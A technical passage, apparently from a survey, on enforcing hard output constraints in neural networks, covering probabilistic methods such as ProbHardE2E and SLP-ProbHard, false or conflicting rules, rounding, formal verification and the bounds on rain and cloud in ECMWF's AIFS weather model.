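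The lump of probability at zero suits rainfall, which is exactly zero on many days. A smooth distribution can't represent this because it gives no probability to any exact value. A network trained with the clipping in place can learn the right size for the lump. To give a 60% chance of a dry day, for example, it has to predict a μ of about −0.25σ. But μ and σ also determine the chance of heavy rain, so a clipped normal distribution may get that chance wrong even when it gives the right chance of a dry day.

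If the true value rarely or never sits exactly on the limit, the lump is an artefact. A 15.9% chance of zero flow makes no sense for a large river that never dries up. Some cases are mixed, such as a patient's highest and lowest haemoglobin readings, which are equal after one test but usually differ after ten. Clipping is riskier if the network was trained without it, because the size of the lump then depends only on how much of the bell curve crosses the limit.

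The usual score for such forecasts does not reveal a false lump. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares two independent samples, Y and Y′, with the true value y:

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½·E|Y − Y′|

E stands for the average over samples, and lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single value, the score is the absolute error. In the example, clipping lowers the CRPS by 0.007 mm whatever the true rainfall is, so the score improves even if the lump of probability at zero is wrong. To check the lump, a forecaster has to compare the predicted chance of an exact zero with how often zeros occur.

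Throwing away the negative samples and drawing new ones avoids the lump, but it raises the mean further, to 1.29 mm.

### Expert regions in the prior

*Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to build rules into a probabilistic network. It made forbidden outputs unlikely instead of moving them to allowed values. The networks have a probability distribution over their weights. The developer chooses an initial distribution, called the prior, and training shifts it towards weights that fit the data. Each draw of weights gives one prediction, and many draws give a range of predictions.

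Experts know about outputs and not about weights, so they can't easily write their knowledge into an ordinary prior. Yang and colleagues let them mark regions where the output should or should not be. For a forbidden region, the method multiplies the ordinary prior by

exp(−γ · v(W))

where v(W) is the average violation of a network with weights W, measured at inputs sampled from the region, and γ sets the strength of the rule.

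This factor gets small but never reaches zero, so weights that break the rule keep some probability. Its logarithm is −γ·v(W), so it acts as a penalty added to the loss. The method therefore shares the weaknesses of penalties. It checks the rule only at sampled inputs, and enough contrary data can outweigh the penalty.

The second weakness appeared in a test on intensive-care records, where the network predicted whether a patient with low blood pressure would get treatment. The rule was that anyone with a mean pressure below 65 should be treated. The new prior cut violations from 11.7% to 3.9% when Yang and colleagues removed such patients from the training data, but only from 13.2% to 12.6% with those patients included, presumably because some of them had gone untreated.

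In another test, networks used noisy measurements to predict a person's shoulder angles a sixth of a second ahead. The new prior cut the probability of an infeasible angle from 18.4% to less than 0.001%, but the typical error rose by about two-thirds. The limits were the most extreme angles in the recorded motions, so the prior also lowered the probability of angles that a more flexible person could reach.

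### ProbHardE2E: projecting the distribution

*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) extends projection from single forecasts to distributions. In its method, ProbHardE2E, a network predicts a mean and a covariance, which describes how uncertain the outputs are and how they vary together. A layer then projects this distribution onto the feasible set, and gradients pass back through the layer during training.

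The layer can measure distance in two ways. The orthogonal version treats all outputs equally, while the oblique version moves uncertain outputs further. Suppose a network predicts 2 mm of total rain, 1.5 mm of convective rain and 1 mm of large-scale rain, so the two parts exceed the total by 0.5 mm. The orthogonal version changes each number by a sixth of a millimetre. If the convective part has three times the variance of each of the other two, the oblique version lowers it by 0.3 mm and changes the others by 0.1 mm each, giving 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9 mm.

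For linear equality rules like this one, a projected normal distribution is still normal, and every sample from it satisfies the rule. The CRPS of a normal distribution also has an exact formula, so training needs no samples. Versions that drew 100 samples per training step took 3.3 to 4.6 times as long.

Inequalities are harder because the method generally approximates the projected distribution by projecting the mean and using the slope of the projection there to adjust the spread. For rain with a mean and standard deviation of 1 mm, the mean already satisfies the constraint and the slope is 1, so the forecast doesn't change and 15.9% of the samples are still negative. Utkarsh and colleagues recognise the problem and project each sample separately at inference. In this example, that is the same as clipping and puts the same lump of probability at zero. The forecast used at inference then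 differs from the one that would be scored in training with this approximation.

Their evidence on inequalities is also limited. They tested only one case, a moving step-shaped wave with a limit on how much the solution could go up and down, and imposed a relaxed form of that limit as a regularisation term. Negative samples became less likely, but the test did not include non-negativity as a constraint.

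The time-series tests used only linear equalities, such as the requirement that regional tourist numbers add up to the national total. The table gives the CRPS in thousandths, averaged over five runs. HierE2E is an earlier method that projects samples during training.

| Data | Oblique | Orthogonal | Oblique, only at inference | HierE2E | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian employment | 36.1 | 28.6 | 45.8 | 50.5 | 38.2 |
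| Australian tourism, 89 series | 98.9 | 82.4 | 100.7 | 103.1 | 92.5 |
| Australian tourism, 555 series | 155.2 | 156.4 | 176.9 | 161.3 | 158.1 |
| Road traffic | 55.0 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| Wikipedia page views | 212.1 | 215.8 | 264.7 | 216.5 | 229.4 |

ProbHardE2E had the best score on three of the five datasets. On the smaller tourism dataset, a statistical method missing from the table did better, with 77.1. On road traffic, the network without rules was the most accurate, though its forecasts did not sum correctly. Several of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs. For page views, the oblique version led HierE2E by 4, but its score varied by about 29 between runs.

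On all five datasets, the oblique version beat the same projection applied only at inference, but neither way of measuring distance was better throughout. In a separate set of four physical simulations, the orthogonal version had the lower CRPS on three. On the fourth, where a sharp front moves through a material, the oblique version's CRPS was about half the orthogonal version's.

### SLP-ProbHard: sampling free coordinates

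In Bekele and D'Oria's SLP-ProbHard, the network predicts a distribution over unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula, such as the ordering and fraction formulas described earlier, turns every draw into a permitted output. This works only for rules that have such a formula.

The formula also determines which single values get positive probability. If it uses ReLU, all negative draws become zero, so zero gets a positive probability. If it squares the draw, zero is a possible output but has probability zero. Softplus never outputs zero. All three satisfy y ≥ 0, but only ReLU gives a dry day a positive probability.

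With several outputs, the choice of coordinates also affects which joint distributions the network can predict. Suppose the network draws large-scale and convective rain independently, each with a ReLU, and adds them to get the total. A dry day requires both to be zero. If the chance of a dry day is 60%, the two probabilities of zero must multiply to 0.6, which leaves at most about a 5% chance that both kinds of rain fall. If the network instead draws the total and the convective fraction, that chance can be as high as 40%. The feasible set is the same in both cases, but the first design can't represent a day that will probably be dry and otherwise bring both kinds of rain.

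Bekele and D'Oria measured such lumps on lists of artificial values in increasing order. In the data, neighbouring values were exactly equal about a quarter of the time. With five values per list, their method produced ties 21% of the time and nearest-point projection 40%. With 40 values, the figures were 24% and 89%. Projection creates a tie whenever neighbours come out in the wrong order, so (1, 3, 2) becomes (1, 2.5, 2.5). The test favoured their method, because the data came from a formula of the same kind. On five shares that add up to one, projection was closer. A quarter of the true shares were zero, while projection set 24.6% to zero and their method 18.0%.

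### A direct comparison

Bekele and D'Oria also compared their method with ProbHardE2E, using its published code with a different rule matrix. The artificial task had 11 outputs linked by three linear equalities, leaving eight free coordinates. Both methods used the same kind of network, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

| Measure | SLP-ProbHard | ProbHardE2E |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2957 | 0.2997 |
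| Absolute error | 0.3930 | 0.3947 |
| CRPS | 0.2901 | 0.2868 |
| True values inside the 90% interval | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| Median running time | 1.6 ms | 3.2 ms |

Neither method's predictions violated a constraint by more than 0.00001. SLP-ProbHard's averages were slightly more accurate, while ProbHardE2E described the uncertainty slightly better. The differences in error and CRPS were all below 2%, and the methods did not clearly differ on a version of the CRPS that scores all outputs together.

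SLP-ProbHard's weaker CRPS may come from drawing its eight numbers independently. In a separate test, letting them vary together lowered its CRPS from 0.289 to 0.284. The comparison between methods covers only equality constraints, so it doesn't show which method better handles the lumps of probability at inequality limits.

### River flows in seven basins

The main practical test of SLP-ProbHard was the study of seven Italian river basins. Each of its 756 samples describes one basin in one season between 1996 and 2022. The networks used rainfall, temperature and basin data to predict the seven ordered flow levels described earlier. They were trained on the years up to 2014, and the 112 test samples came from 2019 to 2022.

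Bekele and D'Oria described the same flows in three ways. The first used the seven levels directly. The second added the differences between neighbouring levels and required only that these match the levels, so it did not enforce order or non-negativity. The third used the lowest flow, the range, and each step's share of the range. The alternative in the table corrects forbidden samples during training. It projects them to the nearest allowed point for the first two descriptions and uses five rounds of approximate correction for the third.

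| Version | CRPS: SLP-ProbHard | CRPS: correction | Inside 90% interval: SLP-ProbHard | Inside 90% interval: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered levels | 3.71 | 3.89 | 72% | 76% |
| Levels and differences | 3.70 | 3.63 | 71% | 75% |
| Lowest flow, range and shares | 4.05 | 4.18 | 65% | 63% |

Every sample obeyed the rules of its version, but the forecasts were overconfident. SLP-ProbHard's 90% intervals missed the true value about 30% of the time, instead of the expected 10%. For the ordered levels, its intervals were on average over 50% wider than those from projection, yet they contained the true value less often.

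In the third version, the best forecasts came from a network trained without the rules and corrected only afterwards. It had a CRPS of 3.57, and 82% of the true values fell inside its intervals. In the second version, correcting afterwards gave a worse CRPS than correcting during training (3.72 instead of 3.63). Bekele and D'Oria did not identify the cause of the difference in the third version. The test data covered four years from the same seven basins, so the ranking could easily change elsewhere.

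### Steering a pretrained generator

Some generative models produce samples instead of predicting a mean and spread. A flow-matching model, for example, starts each sample from random noise and turns it into a realistic outcome in many small steps. Only the finished sample has to satisfy the constraints, so projecting the partial sample onto the feasible set after every step restricts its path unnecessarily and can make the result less realistic.

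*HardFlow* (2025) instead treats sampling as a control problem. At inference, an optimiser steers the sampling steps so that the final sample meets the constraints. The optimiser can also limit how far this steering shifts the samples from the distribution the model learned.

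## What the guarantee covers at inference time

A developer who adds a rule to a network wants to know whether the rule will hold on new inputs, even ones unlike the training data. The table lists the possible guarantees from weakest to strongest, with one method for each.

| Guarantee | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Penalty in the loss | Nothing |
| On the training data | Constraint Guided Gradient Descent | A smooth loss, the right correction direction and suitable step sizes |
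| With high probability | Testing the finished network on fresh inputs | Future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs |
| In the limit of many steps | DC3 with linear rules | A small enough step size and no cap on the number of steps |
| To a tolerance | ENFORCE | The correction converges before the steps run out |
| For every input | CAffNet | Linear rules that at least one output satisfies |

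DeepSaDe comes just below the last row, because its proof covers every input in a box but none outside it.

The high-probability guarantee is based on the chance that n random test inputs all pass, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the network breaks a rule on a fraction p of inputs. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is 5%, so a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%. A system that makes a forecast every minute could still break the rule about 500 times a year. The calculation also fails if the kind of input changes after testing. In *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, Kong, Zhang and Liu point out that networks trained to solve puzzles such as Sudoku keep breaking the rules on unfamiliar kinds of problem, even when their confidence scores are high.

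A guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't bound the violation after a given number of steps. When Min and Azizan trained on data from only part of the range, DC3's average violation was 0.43, compared with 0.60 for a plain network. Zhao and colleagues put FSNet, a 2025 method that uses an optimiser to reduce violations, in the same class as DC3. A guarantee to within a tolerance is more useful in practice because the layer measures the remaining violation and can report when it exceeds the tolerance.

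Even a guarantee for every input depends on the rules being compatible and true, the limits being right, and the arithmetic being exact enough.

### Rules that contradict each other

A developer can check fixed rules for contradictions once, but rules that depend on the input can be compatible for one input and contradictory for the next. Suppose a network estimates how much rain has fallen on a field. If a rain gauge sets a floor of 5 mm and a radar estimate sets a ceiling of 3 mm, no prediction can satisfy both rules.

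No output satisfies both rules, and each method fails differently. HardNet-Aff turns a raw estimate of 2 mm into 5 mm and a raw estimate of 6 mm into 3 mm, so the wetter estimate gets the lower output. DC3's correction steps would settle at 4 mm, which breaks both rules by 1 mm. CAffNet discards every candidate that breaks a rule, so it has none left to return.

Software can detect these cases before making the correction. HardNet-Aff requires the rows of its rule matrix to be linearly independent, so for every combination of rule values there is an output that produces it. A contradiction is then possible only if one rule's lower bound is above its own upper bound, which software can check by comparing the two. For other linear rules, a linear program can determine whether a permitted output exists. The developer still has to decide what the system should do when there isn't one, such as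 drop the less reliable limit.

### Limits from a faulty sensor

A layer enforces the limit it receives, and that limit may be wrong. Suppose a motor can deliver at most 20 newton-metres of torque at its current speed. If the speed sensor reads too low and the calculated limit is 24, a prediction of 23 passes, although it exceeds the true limit by 3. If the sensor reads too high and the calculated limit is 16, the layer lowers a correct prediction of 19 to 16.

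If the calculated limit is never wrong by more than 4 newton-metres, the developer can subtract 4 from it so that every output obeys the true limit. The layer may then rule out up to 8 newton-metres that the motor could deliver, and adding margins to several constraints at once can leave no permitted output.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, studied a similar problem with real data. They predicted river flow in 530 US basins using two rainfall records that disagree about long-term totals. One of their networks had to account for all the water, which it could lose to unmeasured processes such as evaporation but gain only from the recorded rain. Over a long period, its predicted flow therefore couldn't exceed the recorded rainfall, which is an inequality constraint whose limit comes from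 measurements. If the record understates the rain in a wet basin, the true flow can exceed that limit.

Strict water balance appeared to reduce overall skill. The unconstrained network learned to compensate for errors in the rainfall data, and the balance rule makes this harder. But Frame and colleagues found that this effect explained only a small part of the gap in skill between neural networks and conventional hydrological models, which also conserve water.

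### Rounding error

The proofs for enforcement layers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits. Air pressure at sea level is roughly 100,000 pascals, and near that value neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a layer that computes pressures in pascals can miss a limit by that much.

In Bekele and D'Oria's main test, outputs missed the equality rules by about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and about 10⁻¹⁵ with 64-bit numbers. The errors grew with problem size. With 97 outputs, 33 equality rules and 32-bit numbers, the violation rate at a threshold of 0.00001 was 1.9% for their method and 39.6% for projection.

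Some formulas still satisfy their constraints after rounding. The functions max and min return one of their inputs unchanged, so clipping to a range adds no rounding error. Multiplying total rain by a fraction between 0 and 1 can't round to more than the total, because the total is a number that the computer can represent. Rounding can break the constraint in formulas that subtract a calculated correction, such as projection and HardNet-Aff, which often place the output exactly on the boundary.

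A violation of 10⁻⁷ mm of rain is harmless to a person reading the forecast, but it can crash a program that takes the square root of t − c. Developers can avoid this by enforcing a slightly stricter limit or by clipping the result at the end.

### A rule that is false

If a rule is false, the true value y can lie outside the feasible set. By definition, no permitted output is closer to y than the nearest permitted point. For every permitted output z,

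‖z − y‖ ≥ distance from y to C(x)

More data, a larger network or longer training can't reduce the error below this distance. Universal approximation theorems don't help either, because they cover only targets that satisfy the constraints.

If the truth y breaks a single linear rule aᵀy ≤ b, its distance from the nearest allowed prediction is (aᵀy − b)/‖a‖. For example, if an expert wrongly believes that convective rain c never exceeds half the total t, the rule is c − t/2 ≤ 0. True rainfall of (t, c) = (2, 1.5) breaks this rule by 0.5, and ‖a‖ is about 1.12, so any prediction that obeys the rule has an error of at least about 0.45. Projection would move even a perfect prediction of (2, 1.5) to (2.2, 1.1).

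The same arithmetic has more serious consequences for blood glucose. Suppose a developer forces every forecast to be at least 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose, because healthy values are above it. A patient's glucose is about to fall to 50, and the raw network predicts 52. The layer raises this to 70, which increases the error from 2 to 20. An alarm that sounds when the forecast drops below 70 can never sound, however low the patient's glucose falls. The layer returns 70 whether the raw prediction was 69 or 40, so someone suspicious of a forecast of exactly 70 still can't tell how low the raw prediction was.

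Average error would barely reveal the problem. If 2% of readings are below 70 and those readings average 60, a forecaster that is perfect except for its floor of 70 has a mean absolute error of only 0.2 mg/dL, even though it misses every low. A floor of zero would have been safe, since a concentration can't be negative.

Forecasts that give probabilities have the same flaw, because every sample is at or above 70 and so the predicted chance of a low is zero. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) proves a limit on the harm that wrong rules can do to sequence models. The limit depends on how much probability the unconstrained model gave to the outcomes on which the wrong and the true rules disagree. If an unconstrained glucose forecast gives a 3% chance of a low, removing the lows changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, but it also removes the forecast's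 warning of a low.

A wrong rule used as a penalty, by contrast, only biases training, as *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) points out in its study of rules written by language models.

### Experiments with imperfect knowledge

Imperfect knowledge can still help if it doesn't rule out any output. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) constrains a network's response to one input, averaged over the other inputs. In one test, the supplied response curve had roughly the right shape but could not match the true one. Training with it still improved both performance measures at every training size. With 50 examples, applying the imperfect curve at evenly spaced points worked better than applying the true curve at points drawn from the data.

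Networks can also compensate for a false assumption inside the model. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, had a network adjust the settings of a simple hydrological model from day to day, using data from British rivers. In one deliberately nonsensical version, rain went straight to the deepest store and then moved up through the soil. Across their tests, the predictions depended mostly on the network, and the imposed structure often added little or made the task harder. In some cases the network held settings constant or varied them so that parts of the structure cancelled out. A network can't compensate this way for a false rule in its final layer, because nothing after that layer can undo the correction.

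Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a rule is true. In a prostate cancer study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), models with and without constraints from clinicians performed about equally well, except with very small training sets. The glucose example shows that even a dangerous rule can leave accuracy unchanged. Counting how often past true values break a rule, before enforcing it, is a more direct check.

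### When a correction hides a failure

A constraint layer can hide a fault in the network. Suppose a fault causes the rainfall network to output (2, 300). With (2, 1) as its interior point, RAYEN returns (2, 2), as it would for a raw output of (2, 2.1). Someone who sees only the final forecast can't tell the two cases apart. Without the layer, the forecast would show 300 mm of convective rain in a total of 2 mm, which is an obvious error.

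A system can log the size of every correction and raise an alarm when one is unusually large. With nearest-point projection, if the true value obeys the rules and the feasible set is convex, the raw error is at least as large as the distance moved. For (2, 300) that distance is 211 mm, so an operator can tell from the log, before any rain gauge reading arrives, that the raw forecast was badly wrong.

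A small correction is much weaker evidence about a forecast's error than a large one. The forecast (2, 0.1) needs no correction, yet its error is 1.4 mm. Large corrections can also be routine in a network trained through its constraint layer, because saturation lets raw outputs drift far past the limits without affecting the loss. The developer should therefore set the alarm threshold from corrections on ordinary validation data or penalise raw violations during training.

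Logging corrections would help in the glucose example too, but only if the developer added the floor after training. The log would then show an 18 mg/dL correction when the raw forecast was 52 mg/dL. If the network had trained through a clipped floor, it would have received no gradient when its raw forecast was below 70, and the size of the correction would carry little information about how low the glucose might go. Repeated corrections in the same conditions can result from an error in the network, a false rule or a faulty sensor.

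### Verification after training

A developer can try to prove that a trained network already obeys the rule, instead of changing its outputs. A verifier takes the network, a set of inputs and the rule, and searches for either a proof that the rule holds for every input in the set or a counterexample. It may run out of time before finding either.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it also proves every property that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier never gives false assurance, though it may fail to prove a rule that the network obeys.

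A verifier can be sound but incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a rule that holds. For example, suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the rule is that the output must not exceed 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2, which can't prove the rule. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one term is zero in each half and the bound falls to 1. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can make a sound method complete, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

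Min and Azizan wrote that verifiers that are both sound and complete had not scaled to practical networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The table shows the results on three sets of problems for α,β-CROWN, which was the best tool on each set and won the competition.

| Problems | Network size (weights and biases) | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
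|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition with altered pixels | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-grid limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Deliberately hard image problems | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The power-grid problems are the closest to output rules. The verifier checks whether a network's predicted settings stay within a tolerance of the grid's physical and operating limits when demand varies around a known pattern. In six cases it found a demand for which the settings fell outside the tolerance.

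The first row is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because each proof covers only small changes to one image. Another benchmark requires proofs over a whole bounded range of states, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and biases and at most six inputs. An enforcement layer covers every input to a network of any size, as long as the layer's assumptions hold.

Verifiers can check some rules that enforcement layers can't enforce. Correcting one output at a time can't guarantee that a prediction rises when an input rises, because that rule compares two predictions. A new problem format in the 2026 competition supports such comparisons. In a benchmark that tests whether aircraft collision-avoidance networks respond in a consistent direction, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 problems. A similar check might have caught the glucose forecasters that responded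 in the wrong direction to a change in insulin.

Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, solved 2,637 and had 94 such results. On a benchmark of small image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so any wrong proofs would be hard to notice.

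Rounding complicates verification too. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the problem's conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a rule while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof, though one whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points.

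Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds, and its result can depend on the hardware and the order of additions. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. They used such differences to build networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of these hidden behaviours. Because they deliberately built the networks to fail, the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail this way.

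A check on each finished output avoids much of this gap, because it tests the numbers the deployed system produced. Kong and colleagues recommend such checks wherever they take little computation. Checking a completed n×n Sudoku grid takes on the order of n² operations, while finding a solution can take exponential time. Checking an inequality constraint takes a single evaluation of g(x, y). When an output fails, the system needs a fallback, such as a simpler forecast or a warning that no reliable forecast is available.

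## Bounded outputs in operational weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses hard constraints in its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which runs four times a day alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes how limits on rain, cloud and humidity were built into AIFS Single, the version that produces one forecast rather than an ensemble.

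AIFS Single predicts global weather on a grid with points about 30 km apart. It is trained to minimise squared error, and it uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by rollout, using its predictions as input to the next step. These inputs include temperature, wind and humidity but not rainfall, so an impossible rainfall forecast can't affect later steps.

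### Negative rain, drizzle and inconsistent totals

The last experimental version, AIFS 0.2.1, had no limits on its outputs. Its 24-hour forecast from 1 June 2023 contained negative rainfall, and in many places more convective rain than total rain. GraphCast, another machine-learned weather model, also predicted negative rain for that day. At the time, ECMWF clipped negative rainfall to zero after the forecast.

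Clipping does not reduce excess drizzle, which was the more serious fault. Forecasters measure this excess with the frequency bias index, the number of times a forecast predicts an event divided by the number of times it happens. If it rains on 40 days and the forecast predicts rain on 60, the index is 1.5. Compared with European weather stations in 2023, AIFS 0.2.1 predicted light rain (under 1 mm in 24 hours) far too often and rain above 10 mm too rarely. The IFS also predicts light rain too often, though by much less.

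GraphCast and a third model, FuXi, predicted the same excess drizzle on the June day. Their designs differ a lot from AIFS's, so Moldovan and colleagues looked for the cause in how such models learn to predict rain.

### A bound for each variable

The new final layer uses the simple formulas described earlier for single ranges and for parts of a whole. Moldovan and colleagues list the variables in their 2025 preprint:

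| Bound | Variables |
|---|---|
| ReLU: zero or more | Total rain and snow, runoff, solar radiation at the surface, water vapour in the air column, humidity at 13 heights |
| Clipped to 0–1 | Total cloud cover, soil moisture at two depths |
| Clipped fraction × total rain and snow | Convective rain, snowfall |
| Clipped fraction × total cloud cover | Low, medium and high cloud |

Several of these variables are often exactly zero, for example solar radiation at night or runoff in a dry desert. ReLU and clipping can both produce an exact zero.

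Softmax can't output exact zeros, which matters when comparing AIFS with an earlier use of hard constraints in climate science. Harder and colleagues (2024) used a softmax in downscaling, which turns a coarse climate map into a finer one. Moldovan and colleagues cite this work as a precursor because the softmax kept quantities such as atmospheric water content from going negative. Softmax suits downscaling because it produces positive shares that sum to one. If a coarse cell has an average of 10 units and covers four fine cells, multiplying the four shares by 40 gives four positive values that still average 10. The lack of exact zeros is harmless for water vapour, but in a rainfall forecast it would put a trace of rain everywhere.

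The bounds apply to rescaled values, so their physical meaning depends on the scaling. Developers usually subtract the mean from each variable and divide by the standard deviation before training. If six-hour rainfall had a mean of 0.5 mm, zero on the network's scale would represent 0.5 mm, and a ReLU would make that the lowest possible forecast. For variables with a ReLU, AIFS therefore divides by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

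Convective rain has to be scaled by the same standard deviation as total rain. If each were scaled by its own, say 1 mm for convective rain and 2 mm for total rain, a predicted convective fraction of 1 would give only half the total, and no forecast could make all the rain convective. AIFS therefore uses the standard deviation of total rain to scale total rain, convective rain and snowfall.

The loss also gives convective rain only a tenth of the weight of total rain, which reduces the harm from saturation. In the running example, training with equal weights stopped at (1.75, 1.75). With the AIFS weights it would stop at about (1.95, 1.95), leaving the total close to the correct 2 mm.

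These bounds don't cover every relation between the variables. For example, a completely overcast sky with no low, medium or high cloud would satisfy all of them. They also don't make the forecast conserve mass or energy. Moldovan and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be small over ten days compared with the natural growth of forecast errors, but haven't measured them. The model puts no limits on wind or temperature, so a long rollout isn't guaranteed to stay bounded, unlike with some of the chaotic models above.

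### How much the forecasts improved

The new version also had more training data, more variables and a different training schedule. Its scores for 2023 were about 4% to 6% better than AIFS 0.2.1's across all variables, heights and forecast lengths. Rainfall forecasts improved most, by up to 12% in the first days.

The main rainfall score sorts 24-hour totals into dry, light and heavy, then compares the forecasts with weather-station measurements. On this score, the new version gained about a day of lead time over both AIFS 0.2.1 and the IFS, so its four-day forecast was roughly as good as their three-day forecasts.

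Moldovan and colleagues retrained the network without the bound on total rain, changing nothing else. On forecasts for June to August 2023, the retrained network's rainfall score fell back to about the level of AIFS 0.2.1, so the bound accounts for most of the improvement in rainfall. The score already counts a negative total as dry, so this is also a fair comparison between the bound and clipping negative values afterwards. The experiment removed only one bound, so it doesn't show whether the limits on cloud, humidity or convective rain made those forecasts more accurate.

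Another network was retrained with the bounds but on less data. Its training data excluded 2021 and 2022 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and included recent operational data from only 2019 and 2020 instead of 2016 to 2022. Its scores for temperature and pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere were close to those of AIFS 0.2.1, so most of the upper-air improvement came from the extra data, although the comparison is inexact because AIFS 0.2.1 also had an additional training phase. The retrained network's forecasts were also less blurred than those of AIFS 0.2.1, an improvement that the scores didn't reflect.

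The rainfall improvement was uneven. The new version still predicts light rain slightly more often than the IFS does. Moldovan and colleagues also used the Peirce skill score, which is the share of wet days correctly predicted minus the share of dry days with a false alarm. If the forecast in the example above correctly predicted all 40 wet days but gave false alarms on 20 of the 60 dry days, it would score 1 − 20/60, or 0.67. For rain between 1 and 10 mm, AIFS scored significantly higher than the IFS. For rain above 10 mm, it scored lower and predicted such rain too rarely.

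The ReLU has no upper limit, so the bounds don't cause that shortfall by cutting off high values. Before the February 2025 floods in Queensland, AIFS forecast more than 300 mm of rain in 24 hours in some places. Moldovan and colleagues attribute the missing heavy rain to the coarse grid and to the squared-error loss, which favours smooth forecasts.

### Negative numbers that mean "no rain"

Bounding rainfall with a ReLU during training improves forecasts so much partly because the network can still use negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. When Moldovan and colleagues removed the ReLU from the trained network, the raw rainfall was strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. The network had learned to output negative numbers for dry weather, and more negative ones where it was drier.

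On the discussion page for *AIFS 1.1.0* (2025), the first anonymous reviewer called this the paper's most interesting result but found the explanation inadequate and asked where the pattern came from. The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so the rainfall error gives no information during training about how negative the raw output should be.

*Response to Reviewers*, by Moldovan and colleagues, explains that the network calculates rainfall from the same internal description of the atmosphere as humidity and the other variables. Training on errors in those variables keeps improving the description even where the rainfall error has no effect. The part of the network that turns this description into rainfall learns that drier air means less rain, and it continues this trend below zero.

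Moldovan and colleagues tested this idea on one five-day forecast. Where the raw rainfall was negative, its correlation with humidity and water vapour was about 0.3, so a linear relationship with humidity explains only about 9% of the variation. They point out that each step of the forecast has over 500,000 grid points, but neighbouring points share the same weather and are far from independent.

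### An ambiguity at zero

Moldovan and colleagues also argue that, without a bound, the squared error confuses dry weather with drizzle. Suppose the network predicts −0.2 mm on a dry day. The slope of the squared error is

2 × (−0.2 − 0) = −0.4

so training raises the forecast. Now suppose that it predicts 0.25 mm and 0.45 mm falls. The slope is

2 × (0.25 − 0.45) = −0.4

which is the same correction. In one case the network has only predicted an impossible number for a dry day, while in the other it has underestimated real rain.

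The corrections also don't cancel out when the forecast is zero. Let μ be the average rainfall observed in nearly dry cases. Some of these cases have a little rain and none has a negative amount, so μ is above zero. If the network forecasts ε, the average slope of the squared error is 2(ε − μ), so training settles only at ε = μ. For example, if nine of ten similar cases are dry and the tenth has 0.5 mm, an unbounded network moves towards forecasting 0.05 mm for all ten.

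The ReLU turns a raw output of −0.2 mm into a forecast of zero. On a dry day this is correct, so there is no error to push the raw output upward. Raw outputs for dry cases can stay anywhere below zero, which leaves the positive values for rain.

A ReLU that keeps predicted rainfall from going negative doesn't change which forecast has the lowest squared error. If the network can't tell apart ten cases, nine dry and one with 0.5 mm of rain, the best forecast is still 0.05 mm. But the ReLU also lets the network stay at zero, because once its raw output is negative, none of the ten cases gives it a gradient, including the rainy one. Part of the reduction in drizzle could therefore come from missed rain that training doesn't correct.

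The argument is stronger where the network can recognise dry weather from its inputs. To predict dry weather correctly, an unbounded network must then output exactly zero, while a bounded one only needs to produce a negative value before the bound is applied.

Moldovan and colleagues compared the two networks' outputs on the same five-day forecast:

| Share of grid points | No bound on total rain | Bound on total rain |
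|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative rain | about 10% | about 30% |
| Up to 0.5 mm in six hours | about 60% | about 40% |

With the bound, the model predicts no rain over about a fifth of the globe where it had previously predicted drizzle. The comparison doesn't include observed rainfall, but the station data suggest the change was in the right direction, since even the bounded version predicts light rain slightly too often.

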